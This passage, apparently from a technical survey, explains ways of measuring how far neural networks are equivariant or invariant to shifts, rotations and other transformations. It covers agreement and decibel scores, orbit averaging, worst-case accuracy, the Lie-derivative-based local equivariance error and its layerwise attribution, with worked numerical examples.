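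The tester also has to choose the transformations and how to apply them. A one-pixel shift moves a 32-pixel-wide image by 3% of its width but a 224-pixel-wide one by only 0.4%. Shifting leaves an empty strip at one edge. For CIFAR-10, Zhang filled this strip with the pixels pushed off the opposite edge, and for ImageNet took crops at different positions in a larger image. Wrapping the pixels around keeps all the information, so if the network's convolutions also wrap around, any error comes from the network and not from the border.

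### Agreement of predicted classes

For a classifier, a simple test is whether it assigns the same class to two shifted versions of an image. Zhang measured

agreement = probability that the top class of f(g₁x) equals the top class of f(g₂x)

where g₁ and g₂ are random shifts. A standard ResNet-50 from 2019 scored 89.2% on ImageNet, so two shifts of the same photograph received different classes about one time in nine. Blurring the feature maps before each downsampling step raised agreement to 91.3%. Doubling the number of layers without blurring raised it only to 89.8%. AlexNet, an older network, scored 78.2%.

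Agreement is easy to interpret, but it discards the network's confidence. In a two-class problem, a drop in the probability of "cat" from 51% to 49% counts as a complete failure, while a drop from 99% to 55% counts as no change. Zhang therefore also computed how much the probability of the correct class varied across all shifts of an image.

A network can have high agreement and still classify poorly. One that gives every image the same label scores 100%. In *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, Chaman and Dokmanić (2020) changed how a CNN selects which samples to keep when it downsamples, and its agreement under shifts was 100% even before training. Agreement is therefore best reported with accuracy.

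### Decibel scores for image generators

A network that produces images needs a measure that compares pixels. In *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks*, Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2021) wanted generators whose image details move with the objects they belong to. In the earlier StyleGAN2, fur and hair tended to stick to fixed pixel positions while the animal or face moved.

Their generators start from a set of waves, which software can shift or rotate exactly by changing each wave's phase and direction. Transforming the waves should transform the finished image in the same way. The translation score EQ-T is

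EQ-T = 10 log₁₀(4 / mean squared pixel difference)

Pixel values run from −1 to 1, a range of 2, and the 4 is the square of that range. Karras and colleagues averaged over 50,000 random combinations of an image and a whole-pixel shift of up to an eighth of the image's width in each direction. They compared only the region that both images covered. A higher score is better, and an extra 20 decibels means a typical error one tenth as large.

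They defined two more scores in the same way. EQ-T_frac uses shifts by fractions of a pixel, and EQ-R uses rotations by any angle. The results below are for faces at 256 by 256 pixels:

| Generator | EQ-T | EQ-T_frac | EQ-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2, with waves as input | 16.2 | 16.3 | 10.8 |
| StyleGAN3-T, built for translation | 63.0 | 46.4 | 13.1 |
| StyleGAN3-R, built for rotation too | 66.7 | 45.9 | 40.5 |

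In the first column, the typical pixel error falls from about 15% of the full range for StyleGAN2 to 0.07% for StyleGAN3-T.

The large gap between the first two scores for the StyleGAN3 networks comes mostly from the measuring method. Shifting the reference image by a fraction of a pixel requires estimating values between pixels. Different ways of estimating them give slightly different images, and the generator's output need not match the image produced by the test's method. The two scores agreed reasonably well up to about 40 decibels, but EQ-T_frac never exceeded 50 in any test. A generator that scores 46 is therefore about as equivariant as this test can detect.

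Rotation has the same limit. Rotating an image by 45 degrees also loses some detail, because a square pixel grid can hold finer detail along its diagonals than along its rows and columns. If only the reference image lost this detail, the loss would add to the generator's measured error. Karras and colleagues therefore filtered the other image as if it had undergone the same rotation.

### What whole-pixel shifts miss

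Shifts by whole pixels need no interpolation, but they can hide aliasing completely. For example, suppose a wave repeats every four samples, with the values 1, 0, −1, 0. A ReLU turns these into 1, 0, 0, 0, and the average over all positions is 0.25. If the wave moves by one sample, the ReLU gives 0, 1, 0, 0, and the average is still 0.25. But if the wave moves by half a sample, its values become 0.71, 0.71, −0.71, −0.71, and the average after the ReLU rises to 0.35.

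An invariant output would be the same in all three cases. Applying the ReLU to the continuous wave and averaging gives 0.32 wherever the wave starts. The sampled version does not give this value because the ReLU causes aliasing. A tester who used only whole-sample shifts would conclude that this small network is perfectly invariant.

Whole-pixel shifts reveal aliasing from downsampling, as in Zhang's max-pooling example, because they become fractional shifts in deeper layers. StyleGAN2's first layer is four pixels wide, so a one-pixel shift of a 256-pixel-wide output corresponds to a shift of 1/64 of a pixel in that layer. This probably explains why whole-pixel and fractional shifts give StyleGAN2 almost the same score.

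The problem is worse when each layer is tested separately. Gruver and colleagues applied the EQ-T method to individual layers, shifting each layer's input by whole pixels. An activation function such as ReLU then has no error, because it treats every position alike. When measured with fractional shifts, however, activation functions contribute substantially to the equivariance error.

### Comparing layers of different sizes

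Fractional shifts introduce a choice that matters little at the output but a great deal between layers. The layers of a network differ in their number of values N, which is the number of channels times the height and width of the feature maps. Suppose one layer has 400 values with a typical error of 0.1 each, and another has 10,000 values with a typical error of 0.05. Suppose also that the values themselves are typically about 2 in the first layer and 0.5 in the second:

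| Error measure | Layer with 400 values | Layer with 10,000 values |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the difference | 2 | 5 |
| Divided by √N | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Divided by N | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| Relative to the layer's values | 5% | 10% |

The second layer looks worse by the first and last measures and better by the other two. Dividing by √N gives the typical error per value, which is easy to interpret, while dividing by N makes large layers look better just because they are large. But the typical error per value doesn't show how much a layer's error affects the output, since later layers can amplify or remove it. Gruver and colleagues tried both divisors on real networks and found that the choice radically changed how much each layer appeared to contribute. Their measure, the local equivariance error, avoids this choice by tracing each layer's error to the shared output.

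### Averaging over all transformations

The orbit of an image is the set of all its transformed versions, such as the four quarter turns of a photograph. Averaging any function's outputs over the orbit makes it invariant, because all images in an orbit share that orbit and therefore have the same average. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) calls this symmetrization and mentions taking the largest value over the orbit as an alternative. The earlier example used the largest value when it took the maximum of four edge responses.

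Equivariance requires an extra step. We transform the input by g, run the network, undo g on the output, and only then take the average:

Πf(x) = average over g of g⁻¹f(gx)

For the network with two outputs, undoing the swap turns (1, 2) into (2, 1). Averaging this with (3, 1) gives (2.5, 1). Starting from the flipped image instead gives (1, 2.5), which is (2.5, 1) with its entries swapped.

The same argument works for any function f, provided that g acts linearly on the output. Transforming the input by h first gives

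Πf(hx) = average over g of g⁻¹f(ghx)

Substituting k = gh gives g⁻¹ = hk⁻¹. As g runs through the whole group, so does k, and the expression becomes h times the average of k⁻¹f(kx), which is h Πf(x). This argument doesn't depend on how the network was trained, so averaging makes even a network with random weights perfectly equivariant, though its averaged output may be useless.

Kvinge and colleagues measure how far a network's outputs are from such an average. For invariance, their formula is

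average over x and g of m(f(gx), f̂(x))

where f̂(x) is the plain average of f over the orbit and m is a distance. In the example, the plain average of (3, 1) and (1, 2) is (2, 1.5). Each output is 1.12 away from it, half the invariance error of 2.24 in the first table. The two kinds of score are therefore not interchangeable, even when they describe the same outputs.

Their general formula averages only over transformations that should leave the output unchanged and compares f(gx) with g f̂(x). If every transformation except "do nothing" should change the output, there is nothing to average, and the formula becomes the basic equivariance error. For the features just before the classifier, they divide the error by the average distance between the features of different images. For class probabilities, they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability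 distribution differs from another.

Kvinge and colleagues tested rotations in steps of 45 degrees on handwritten digits and overhead images of ships. They found that networks with random weights can be more invariant than networks that learned invariance or had it built in. If a network's output barely changes from one input to another, it also barely changes when an input is rotated. They suspect the same cause when a trained network appears invariant on images from a completely different domain. A low invariance error is thus evidence of a learned symmetry only if the network distinguishes between images.

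### The orbit average in models of physical systems

*How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries* (Domina, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) uses the equivariant average Πf to study models that predict physical quantities. Its main example, PET, is a transformer-based network that takes the positions and chemical elements of atoms as input. When the atoms rotate together, the predicted energy should stay the same and the predicted forces should rotate with them. Nothing in PET enforces this, but it was trained on randomly rotated examples.

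In plain words, Π rotates the atoms in every direction, collects the model's predictions, rotates each prediction back to the original orientation and averages them. A perfectly equivariant model would give the same answer each time. The equivariance error A is the spread of these answers around their average, much like a standard deviation. Domina and colleagues show that it can be written as

A(f, x) = √(average over g of ‖f(gx)‖² − ‖Πf(x)‖²)

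This holds because each rotated-back prediction is the average, Πf(x), plus a deviation, and the deviations average to zero. The average squared length of the predictions is therefore the squared length of Πf(x) plus the average squared deviation. In the two-output example, the squared lengths are 10 and 5, which average 7.5, and the squared length of (2.5, 1) is 7.25. A is the square root of the difference, 0.25, so it is 0.5. We can check this directly, since (3, 1) and (2, 1) are each 0.5 away from (2.5, 1).

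The formula also saves computation because it needs only one pass over a grid of selected rotations, which a computer has to use to approximate an average over all rotations. The direct definition requires running the model on combinations of two rotations, which may not be on the grid. Atoms have another advantage over images, because rotating a list of coordinates doesn't require estimating pixel values.

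PET's equivariance error was usually much smaller than its total prediction error. The median ratio was 10% for energy, 31% for forces and 26% for stress, a measure of the internal forces in a material. Energy may have been easier partly because the untrained network already tended to produce outputs that don't change under rotation. If the true answer is equivariant, A² is the part of the average squared error that averaging over rotations would remove.

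Domina and colleagues also encountered unresponsive networks. One component of PET's stress prediction became less equivariant during training because its predictions started close to zero, and zero stays the same under every rotation. In another experiment, PET failed to learn a quantity that depends on direction in a complicated way. It predicted values near zero instead, and its equivariance error declined. They recognized this failure by comparing the size of the predictions with that of the correct answers.

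### Average and worst-case error

All these scores are averages, so they can hide rare large errors. A worst-case test replaces the average over transformations by a maximum:

average over x of the maximum over g of ‖f(gx) − g f(x)‖

For a classifier, the corresponding figure is worst-case accuracy, which counts an image as correct only if the network classifies every allowed version of it correctly. This can be much lower than average accuracy. If the test includes 775 versions of each image and the network misclassifies eight of them for every image, its average accuracy is about 99% but its worst-case accuracy is zero.

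Azulay and Weiss drew attention to this kind of brittleness in 2018, when, as Zhang recounts, they showed that small shifts can drastically change a CNN's output. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, searched for the worst combination of a rotation and a shift. They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to roughly 10% of the image's width, and tried 31 angles with five shifts in each direction, which makes 775 combinations. Accuracy fell sharply on all three image collections:

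| Images | Accuracy on unchanged images | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99% | 26% |
| CIFAR-10 | 93% | 3% |
| ImageNet | 76% | 31% |

Random transformations lowered accuracy less, but still by up to 30%. Adding random rotations and shifts to the training images improved accuracy under random transformations, but raised worst-case accuracy on ImageNet only to 34%. Engstrom and colleagues then trained on the worst of ten random versions of each image and took a vote among the network's predictions for several randomly transformed copies of each test image. Together, these changes raised worst-case accuracy to 56%.

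Voting resembles averaging over an orbit but doesn't guarantee invariance, because the copies cover only a limited range. With rotations of up to 15 degrees either way, the votes for an upright image come from angles between −15 and 15 degrees. Rotating the image by 30 degrees beforehand shifts this range to between 15 and 45 degrees. The two ranges overlap only at 15 degrees, so the majority vote can change.

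The measured worst-case error also depends on the search method. Engstrom and colleagues tried following the gradient, repeatedly changing the angle and shift in the direction that most increases the network's error. This search often got stuck because the error has many small peaks across angles and shifts. A failed gradient search is therefore weak evidence that a network is robust to rotations and shifts. Trying every point on a grid of angles and shifts is more reliable, although a finer grid might still reveal a larger error.

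Blurring before downsampling also improves the worst case. Zhang let an adversary choose the shift of each CIFAR-10 image. A network with strong blurring that was trained without shifted images was more robust than a network without blurring that was trained with them.

These worst-case figures are for networks of the 2010s, and current classifiers may not do as badly. Networks can still be sensitive to small transformations, as Michaeli and Soudry's half-pixel test showed in 2025, although it measured an average rather than a worst case. Domina and colleagues examined a model that classifies points along particle tracks in a neutrino detector and had been trained on randomly rotated tracks. Its predictions usually stayed the same when the whole scene was rotated, but a few track segments changed class, especially in fine structures where the model was already unreliable.

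## Measuring small transformations with the Lie derivative

The result of an output test depends on how far the tester shifts or rotates the images. Gruver and colleagues avoid having to choose a distance or angle by measuring how fast equivariance starts to fail as the transformation grows from zero. This rate is the Lie derivative of the network, named after the mathematician Sophus Lie, who studied groups of continuous transformations, such as rotations by any angle.

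Researchers used such rates in training long before anyone used them as a measure. In *Tangent Prop* (1991), Simard, Victorri and colleagues trained networks to have specified derivatives with respect to small shifts, rotations and changes of scale. *A Unified Framework to Enforce, Discover, and Promote Symmetry in Machine Learning* (2023) made the Lie derivative central to all three tasks in its title.

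### Building the measure

Let g_t be a transformation of size t, such as a rotation by t radians, so that g₀ does nothing. The measure takes four steps:

1. Transform the input by g_t and run the network, which gives f(g_t x).
2. Undo the transformation on the output, which gives h_t(x) = g_t⁻¹f(g_t x). For an equivariant network, this equals f(x) for every t.
3. Differentiate at t = 0. The result is the Lie derivative, Lf(x), which is the limit of (h_t(x) − f(x))/t as t shrinks to zero.
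4. Square its length, average over the data, and divide by the number of outputs d.

The final number is the local equivariance error:

LEE(f) = average over x of ‖Lf(x)‖² / d

If the output should be invariant, there is nothing to undo in step 2, and the Lie derivative is the rate at which the output changes.

### Two functions on a circle

Let f be the first coordinate of a point (cos θ, sin θ) on the unit circle, and suppose f should be invariant to rotation. Rotating the point by t changes f from cos θ to cos(θ + t), and the derivative of this at t = 0 is −sin θ. At the top of the circle, a rotation by 0.1 radians changes f from 0 to −0.0998, a rate of −0.998 per radian, which is close to the derivative of −1. The squared derivative, sin²θ, averages 1/2 over the whole circle, so the LEE is 1/2.

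Now let f = cos 4θ. Its Lie derivative is −4 sin 4θ, and the average square is 16 × 1/2 = 8. But a quarter turn adds 90 degrees to θ and so 360 degrees to 4θ, which leaves f exactly the same. The function with the higher LEE is therefore the one with perfect quarter-turn symmetry:

| | First coordinate | cos 4θ |
|---|---|---|
| LEE | 0.5 | 8 |
| Largest change after a 45° turn | 0.77 | 2 |
| Largest change after a 90° turn | 1.41 | 0 |

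A local measure cannot detect this symmetry because it uses only the start of the path from 0 to 90 degrees. A network built to be equivariant to quarter turns could also have a large LEE for rotation. Nor can a local measure test equivariance to mirroring, because a mirroring cannot be made gradually smaller until it leaves the image unchanged.

For small transformations, the LEE predicts the results of ordinary tests. Suppose we rotate an input by two independent random angles a and b, each with mean zero and standard deviation σ. To a first approximation, the two outputs differ by (a − b)Lf(x), so the average squared difference is 2σ² times the average of ‖Lf(x)‖². With σ = 0.1 radians, this gives 0.01 for the first coordinate and 0.16 for cos 4θ. The exact values for normally distributed angles are 0.00995 and 0.148. Gruver and colleagues use the same argument to show that penalizing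 the difference between the outputs for two slightly transformed copies of an image, as is common in training, in effect penalizes the Lie derivative.

### When a zero means full equivariance

A Lie derivative of zero can guarantee equivariance to large transformations as well as small ones. Rotating by t and then by a little more gives

rate of change of h_t(x) at t = g_t⁻¹ Lf(g_t x)

So the rate of change at any later angle is the Lie derivative at the rotated input, with the rotation undone on the output. If the Lie derivative is zero at every input on the path, h_t(x) stays equal to f(x), which is the definition of equivariance.

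This argument holds only if the Lie derivative is zero at every possible input, but the LEE is an average over a data set. Suppose the data consist only of the points at 0 and 180 degrees on the circle, and f is again the first coordinate. Its Lie derivative, −sin θ, is zero at both points, so the LEE is zero. Yet a half turn takes one point to the other and changes f from 1 to −1. Similarly, an LEE of zero on upright photographs would not rule out errors on photographs rotated by 40 degrees.

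If the group has several independent directions, such as horizontal and vertical shifts, the Lie derivative must be zero for each of them. A continuous path must also connect "doing nothing" to every transformation in the group. Gruver and colleagues state a slightly stronger condition, that one steady motion reaches each transformation, but a chain of such motions is enough. Rotations and shifts meet this condition, but a group that includes mirroring does not. For example, a network whose output doesn't change under rotation could still distinguish an S-curve from its mirror image.

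A real network never has an LEE of exactly zero, so a bound on the error is more useful. If the Lie derivative is no longer than ε anywhere on the path, and undoing the transformation doesn't change the length of the output, then a rotation by a radians causes an error of at most aε. For the first coordinate, ε is 1, so the bound for a half turn is about 3.14, but the actual maximum error is 2. The bound for a large rotation can be loose even if the LEE is small. Gruver and colleagues note that equivariance to very large transformations isn't always desirable, for example when a shift moves most of an object out of the picture.

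### Computing it for images

For an image network, a program treats the whole calculation as a function of the rotation angle t. It rotates the image by t, estimates the new pixel values by interpolation, and runs the network. It then rotates the output back if it is a grid of features, or leaves it unchanged if it is a list of class probabilities. Finally, it differentiates the result with respect to t at t = 0.

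Forward-mode differentiation computes the Lie derivative in one pass. It tracks each number's value together with its rate of change with respect to t. For instance, when a weight of 2 multiplies a pixel with value 3 and rate 0.5, the result has value 6 and rate 1. A ReLU passes on the rate if its input is positive and replaces it with zero if the input is negative. The rates of the network's outputs form the Lie derivative. Ordinary backpropagation works from the outputs toward the inputs and would need a separate pass for each output.

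Differentiation avoids two problems with estimating the derivative by running the network at t = 0 and at a small t, such as 0.001, and dividing the difference by t. If t is too large, the estimate includes the curvature of the function, and if it is too small, rounding errors dominate. The sample code from Gruver and colleagues uses PyTorch's *torch.autograd.functional.jvp*, which computes the derivative with two backward passes. The documentation for this function recommends the forward-mode version, *torch.func.jvp*, for better performance.

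Gruver and colleagues express translations as fractions of the image's width, so that results are comparable across image sizes. They also don't have to choose a range of directions, because the Lie derivative for a diagonal shift is a weighted sum of the horizontal and vertical ones.

The interpolation method still affects the result. Gruver and colleagues use bilinear interpolation, which draws straight lines between neighboring pixels along each axis. If three neighbors have the values 2, 5 and 4, the slope is 3 on the left of the middle pixel and −1 on its right. The brightness has no single slope there, so the program has to use one side or the other. They also had to choose how to fill in missing pixels at the border, and they do this by reflecting the image at its edge.

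### What the measure assumes about the output

Like other measures of equivariance error, the LEE can depend heavily on the action assumed for the output, which is the action that step 2 undoes. Suppose a function returns both coordinates of a point on the circle unchanged. Its LEE is zero if the output should rotate with the input. If the output should instead be invariant, the Lie derivative is (−sin θ, cos θ), which always has length 1, and the LEE is 1/2.

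It is reasonable to require class probabilities to be invariant to a small rotation. For a grid of features, Gruver and colleagues assume that the features move with the image and the channels keep their values. This assumption is wrong for features with an orientation. In the earlier steerable example, a small rotation turns part of the horizontal edge response into a vertical one, which counts as an error even though the pair of responses is perfectly equivariant. Schlesinger and colleagues raise this objection for steerable networks in general, and in one of their tests LEE ranked an exactly rotation-equivariant model last.

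LEE also depends on the scale of the output, like any unnormalized error. Using probabilities as the output fixes the scale, because they always add up to 1, but it makes LEE depend on confidence. In a two-class network, the probability p of a class changes at p(1 − p) times the rate of the score it is computed from. That factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0099 at p = 0.99. If a shift disturbs the internal scores of two networks equally, the more confident network therefore has the lower LEE. Also reporting the scores' rate of change, divided by their typical spread, would help separate the effect of confidence from that of symmetry.

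### Splitting the error among layers

The Lie derivative obeys a chain rule, so it can divide a network's error among its layers. Let h be the first part of a network and f the rest. Transforming the features between them and immediately undoing this has no effect, so we can write

g_t⁻¹f(h(g_t x)) = [g_t⁻¹f g_t]([g_t⁻¹h g_t](x))

Each square bracket contains one part of the network, with its input transformed and its output transformed back. When t changes, the result changes for two reasons: the outer bracket changes, and so does the value it receives from the inner one. Differentiating at t = 0 gives

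L(f after h)(x) = (Lf)(h(x)) + J_f (Lh)(x)

The Jacobian matrix J_f contains the rate at which each output of f changes with each input. So f amplifies or reduces the first part's error before it reaches the output.

Repeating this for N layers gives

L(network) = C₁ + C₂ + … + C_N

where Cᵢ is the Lie derivative of layer i multiplied by the Jacobian of all later layers. Each Cᵢ is a list of numbers with one entry per class. Gruver and colleagues use its length, ‖Cᵢ‖, as the layer's contribution.

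These lengths need not add up to the length of the total, because contributions can point in different directions. For example, if C₁ is (3, 0) and C₂ is (−2, 1), their lengths are 3 and 2.24, which add up to 5.24, but C₁ + C₂ is (1, 1), which has a length of 1.41. The second layer has cancelled most of the first one's error, yet it appears as a large source of error. The sum of the lengths is an upper limit on the total's length, and the two are equal only if all contributions point the same way.

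Calculating the Jacobians in full would take a lot of computation, so the method estimates each length with random probes. A probe z is a vector of independent normal random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Its dot product with Cᵢ is a random number whose average square is ‖Cᵢ‖². For Cᵢ = (3, 4), the dot product is 3z₁ + 4z₂, which has a variance of 9 + 16 = 25, the square of the length 5. One ordinary backward pass per probe gives the Jacobian products for all layers. Gruver and colleagues used 100 probes, which leaves a random error of roughly 7% in each length for a single image.

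The contributions also depend on the assumed hidden action, the rule for how intermediate features should change with the input. Suppose the first layer returns both coordinates of a point on the circle and the second returns only the first coordinate. The Lie derivative of the whole network is −sin θ, as before. If we assume that the intermediate features rotate with the input, the first layer contributes no error and the second contributes all of it. If we instead assume that they stay the same, all of the error comes from the first layer. The total is the same in both cases because the hidden action cancels out of the sum.

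This is a smaller problem for translation than for rotation. We can naturally expect every feature map to shift by the same fraction of its width as the image does. But a standard network may exchange channels in an unspecified way when an image rotates, which makes the split of equivariance error among its layers harder to trust.

### Aliasing as a measured error

Gruver and colleagues also prove how much error aliasing causes under translation. Let Alias(n) be the frequency at which a grid of samples represents a wave of frequency n, and let H(n, m) be the strength of the wave with n horizontal and m vertical cycles per image. For a translation in the direction (v₁, v₂), the squared length of the Lie derivative of the sampling step is

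(2π)² Σ H(n, m)² [v₁²(Alias(n) − n)² + v₂²(Alias(m) − m)²]

A wave that the grid can represent has Alias(n) = n and adds nothing to the equivariance error. Other waves add more error the further sampling shifts their frequency.

In the earlier example, sampling eight times per unit of length turned a frequency of 5 into −3, a difference of −8. For a wave of strength 1 shifted horizontally, the formula gives (2π)² × 64 ≈ 2,527, so the Lie derivative has length 50.3.

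We can check this algebraically. Shifting the wave by t multiplies it by e^(−2πi5t). After sampling, its values match those of a wave of frequency −3, so undoing the shift multiplies it by e^(2πi(−3)t). The product is e^(−2πi8t), and its derivative at t = 0 is −16πi, which has size 50.3.

In the same expression, the factor is exactly 1 at t = 1/8, so this error disappears for shifts by whole samples. The same is true of every aliased wave, because aliasing always changes a frequency by a multiple of the sampling rate.

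The two-dimensional formula is exact only for shifts along one axis. For a diagonal shift, a wave's horizontal and vertical errors add before squaring, and the formula omits the resulting cross term. If both frequencies of a wave change by −8, the formula gives 64 + 64 = 128, but a shift in the direction (1, 1) actually gives (−8 − 8)² = 256. A shift in the direction (1, −1) gives zero because the two errors cancel.

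### Which layers contribute most

Gruver and colleagues applied the layerwise method to pretrained ImageNet classifiers from before 2023. The main text gives a sample size of 100 test images, but the appendix says the plots average over 20.

In the convolutional networks, much of the translation error came from downsampling and from activation functions such as ReLU. In the transformers and Mixers, the largest share came from the first step, which turns image patches into tokens. The rest came fairly evenly from the other nonlinear operations: self-attention (in the transformers), the small fully connected networks applied to each token, and LayerNorm, which rescales the values in each token to a standard mean and spread.

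The patch step downsamples the image severely. With an image 224 pixels wide and 16-pixel patches, the network keeps only 14 positions across the image, so it can represent at most 7 cycles per image width. Finer variation in the patch responses is aliased. Michaeli and Soudry considered blurring the image enough to prevent this, but concluded that one filter this strong would remove too much detail. They instead downsampled in a series of smaller steps, with a weaker filter before each.

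The analysis also explains the errors from LayerNorm and attention. LayerNorm divides each token by its own spread, so the divisor varies from place to place and distorts the underlying wave much as an activation function does. Standard attention has a similar effect because it applies an exponential function to the comparisons between tokens. Some other forms of attention avoid this by comparing whole channels. The product of two channels, summed over all positions, doesn't change when both channels shift together.

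Gruver and colleagues then repeated the analysis of a ResNet-50 with other transformations, including rotation, scaling and a distortion that stretches the image along one diagonal and squeezes it along the other. Each layer's share of the error was almost the same as for translation. They concluded that aliasing is the primary source of the error, because they would otherwise have expected a network designed for translation to fail differently under rotation.

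That inference is plausible but not conclusive. The later layers' Jacobians multiply a layer's error under every transformation, so a layer that strongly influences the output could have a large share each time, whatever caused its error. For rotation, the split also relies on the assumption that channels do not mix.

### Comparison with pixel-shift scores

Gruver and colleagues tested single layers with the pixel-shift scores described earlier, using shifts of up to 12.5% of the layer's width. Whole-pixel shifts missed the errors that activation functions introduce, which LEE detects.

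A two-pixel example shows how such an error can appear for small shifts and vanish at a whole-pixel shift. Suppose neighboring pixels have the values 3 and −1. At a fraction t of the way between them, linear interpolation gives 3 − 4t. For small t this is positive, so a ReLU leaves it unchanged. If we apply the ReLU first, the pixels become 3 and 0, and interpolation gives 3 − 3t. The two results differ by t, so the error initially grows at a rate of 1 per pixel. At t = 1, a whole-pixel shift, both results are 0.

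Fractional shifts detect this error but bring back the problem of comparing layers of different sizes, which LEE avoids by measuring every layer's effect on the same class probabilities. As an alternative, Gruver and colleagues calculated a separate LEE for the part of a ResNet-50 up to each layer. The error rose quickly in the early layers and more slowly afterward. However, they had to rescale the outputs to make them comparable, and a ReLU sets so many values to zero that comparing features before and after it remained difficult.

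### Testing the attribution by changing layers

A more direct test of a suspected layer's importance is to change it and retrain the network. Karras and colleagues did this with their image generators, which reduce aliasing by temporarily doubling the resolution around each activation function. Without this step, the whole-pixel score of StyleGAN3-R fell from 66.7 to 40.0 decibels, making the typical pixel error about 22 times as large. At least in this generator, activation functions cause large errors unless their aliasing is reduced. These errors affect the whole-pixel score because a whole-pixel shift of the output is a fractional shift in the generator's smaller early layers.

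Michaeli and Soudry changed several parts of a transformer together. They replaced the patch step, the activation functions and LayerNorm with alias-free versions, removed the position vectors, and made the convolutions wrap around at the border. The table gives the results for the larger of their two models on ImageNet, together with a version whose sampling scheme handles only whole-pixel shifts. The last two columns give the share of images that kept their predicted class after a random shift:

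| Version | Accuracy | Whole-pixel shift | Half-pixel shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.0% | 91.4% | 89.8% |
| Whole-pixel scheme | 81.3% | 100.0% | 94.0% |
| Alias-free | 81.8% | 99.5% | 99.4% |

The alias-free changes removed nearly all of the inconsistency with almost no loss of accuracy, though they made the model slower. This agrees with the layerwise results but can't confirm their ranking of the parts, because the parts changed together. The standard version already used an attention layer that compares channels, so the experiment also doesn't measure how much ordinary attention contributes.

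A layer's effect on equivariance may also differ from its effect on performance. Imamura, Nakamura and colleagues (2025), in *Local Equivariance Error-Based Metrics for Evaluating Sampling-Frequency-Independent Property of Neural Network*, applied LEE to a network that separates a song into vocals, bass, drums and other sounds. The transformation they tested changed the number of sound samples per second. Because the plain LEE varied greatly with the output's scale, they divided the Lie derivative by the size of the output and took the logarithm.

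Imamura and colleagues trained versions of the network with ten different initial filter widths on sound at 32,000 samples per second, and tested how much worse each version became at 8,000 and 16,000. Contrary to their expectation, versions with a lower equivariance error for the whole network lost more quality. When they measured only the middle part of the network, which assigns portions of the sound to each source, a higher error went with a greater loss of quality, and this held for all three methods they tried for isolating that part. The versions differed in only one setting of one architecture, so other networks may behave differently, but a low LEE for a whole network evidently doesn't guarantee that it will perform well on transformed inputs.

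## Measuring hidden layers when their transformation rule is unknown

The task usually determines how a network's output should change when the input is transformed, but nothing specifies how the features in a hidden layer of a standard network should change. If we assume the wrong rule when measuring equivariance, a perfectly equivariant layer can appear to have learned no equivariance at all.

In the earlier example, the horizontal and vertical edge filters have responses h = 5 and v = 2 at the center of rotation, before the ReLU. A counterclockwise quarter turn changes these to −2 and 5, following the rule (h, v) → (−v, h), which holds for every image. A test that checks whether the channels keep their values would give a difference of (−7, 3), which is √2 ≈ 1.41 times as long as the original feature vector. Two unrelated vectors of equal length usually differ by about this much too, because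 they are roughly perpendicular.

A useful measure has to restrict the hidden action (the rule by which the layer's features change), and its result depends on the restriction. Without one, any layer that gives a different output for every image would count as equivariant, even a layer that only scrambled the pixels, because a rule always exists. That rule is to find the image that produced the output, transform it, and run the layer again.

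### Fitting a linear map

Lenc and Vedaldi estimate the rule from data. For a layer f and a transformation g, they look for a matrix A and a vector b such that

f(gx) ≈ A f(x) + b

for every image x. They prefer a linear rule because the next layer also processes the features with linear filters. To find A and b, they minimize the average error on training images plus a penalty on A, and then measure the error on new images.

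They first tried this on HOG features, a hand-designed description of an image that counts edge directions in small cells. HOG is a good check because the right answer is known for some transformations. A half turn, for example, only reorders the numbers. But even for an array of 5 by 5 cells, A has about a million entries, and they had 1,000 training images, so ordinary least squares overfitted badly. Penalizing large entries helped but did not recover the half turn. When they allowed each predicted number to depend on only five of the original ones, the error for the half turn fell to zero.

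Lenc and Vedaldi then turned to AlexNet, a leading image classifier in 2014. For this network, the map first moves the features at each position to their new place, then mixes the channels with small filters that are the same at every position. They fitted some maps to reproduce the features. They trained others on the image labels, by running the early layers on a transformed image, applying the map to compensate, and passing the result to the remaining layers. The table shows the share of ImageNet validation images that the network misclassified with the label-trained maps. It misclassified 43% of unchanged images.

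| Position of the map | Left-right mirroring | Upside-down mirroring | Shrinking by √2 | Quarter turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 44% | 75% | 61% | 75% |
| After layer 1 | 43% | 43% | 45% | 44% |
| After layer 2 | 45% | 46% | 48% | 46% |
| After layer 3 | 45% | 46% | 49% | 47% |
| After layer 4 | 44% | 48% | 49% | 49% |
| After layer 5 | 44% | 51% | 50% | 53% |

A map after layer 1 removes nearly all the error that a quarter turn adds, while a map after layer 5 leaves the error 10 percentage points too high. Lenc and Vedaldi suggest that deeper layers are more specialized, so a perfect map may not exist there for transformations absent from training. Left-right mirroring needs no map because the network already tolerates it. A map does help with shrinking, reducing the error from 61% to 50% or less, although Lenc and Vedaldi claim that shrinking needs no map either.

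The good result for layer 1 is weak evidence of learned symmetry, and success after several ReLUs is more informative. The fitted maps act on the responses before the ReLU, which in layer 1 are a linear function of the pixels. If a linear layer with weights W loses no information, the linear map W g W⁻¹ is exact even if the weights are random.

A fitted map also shows which channels are invariant, because it predicts an invariant channel mainly from that channel itself. To count these channels, Lenc and Vedaldi replaced their rows in the map with rows that copy the channel, up to a scale factor, and accepted the change if classification got no more than 5% worse. For left-right mirroring, the share of invariant channels rose from 54% in layer 1 to almost 100% in layer 5. For quarter turns, the share was 44% in layer 1, 11% in layer 2, and between 22% and 31% in later layers.

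From layer 3 onward, the maps fitted to the features reproduced them more closely, but the maps trained on labels led to far fewer classification errors. A small error in the features can evidently have a large effect on later layers. The table therefore measures how much class information a linear map can recover, which is not quite the same as how exactly the features transform.

### Matching channels

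Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, search for rotated copies directly. They compare each channel c for the transformed image with every channel c′ for the original, after transforming the original's feature maps, and keep the best match:

equivariance of channel c = max over c′ of S(f(gx)_c, g f(x)_c′)

Here S measures the similarity between two feature maps. A separate invariance score, S(f(gx)_c, f(x)_c), compares each channel only with itself. Averaging over channels gives the layer's scores.

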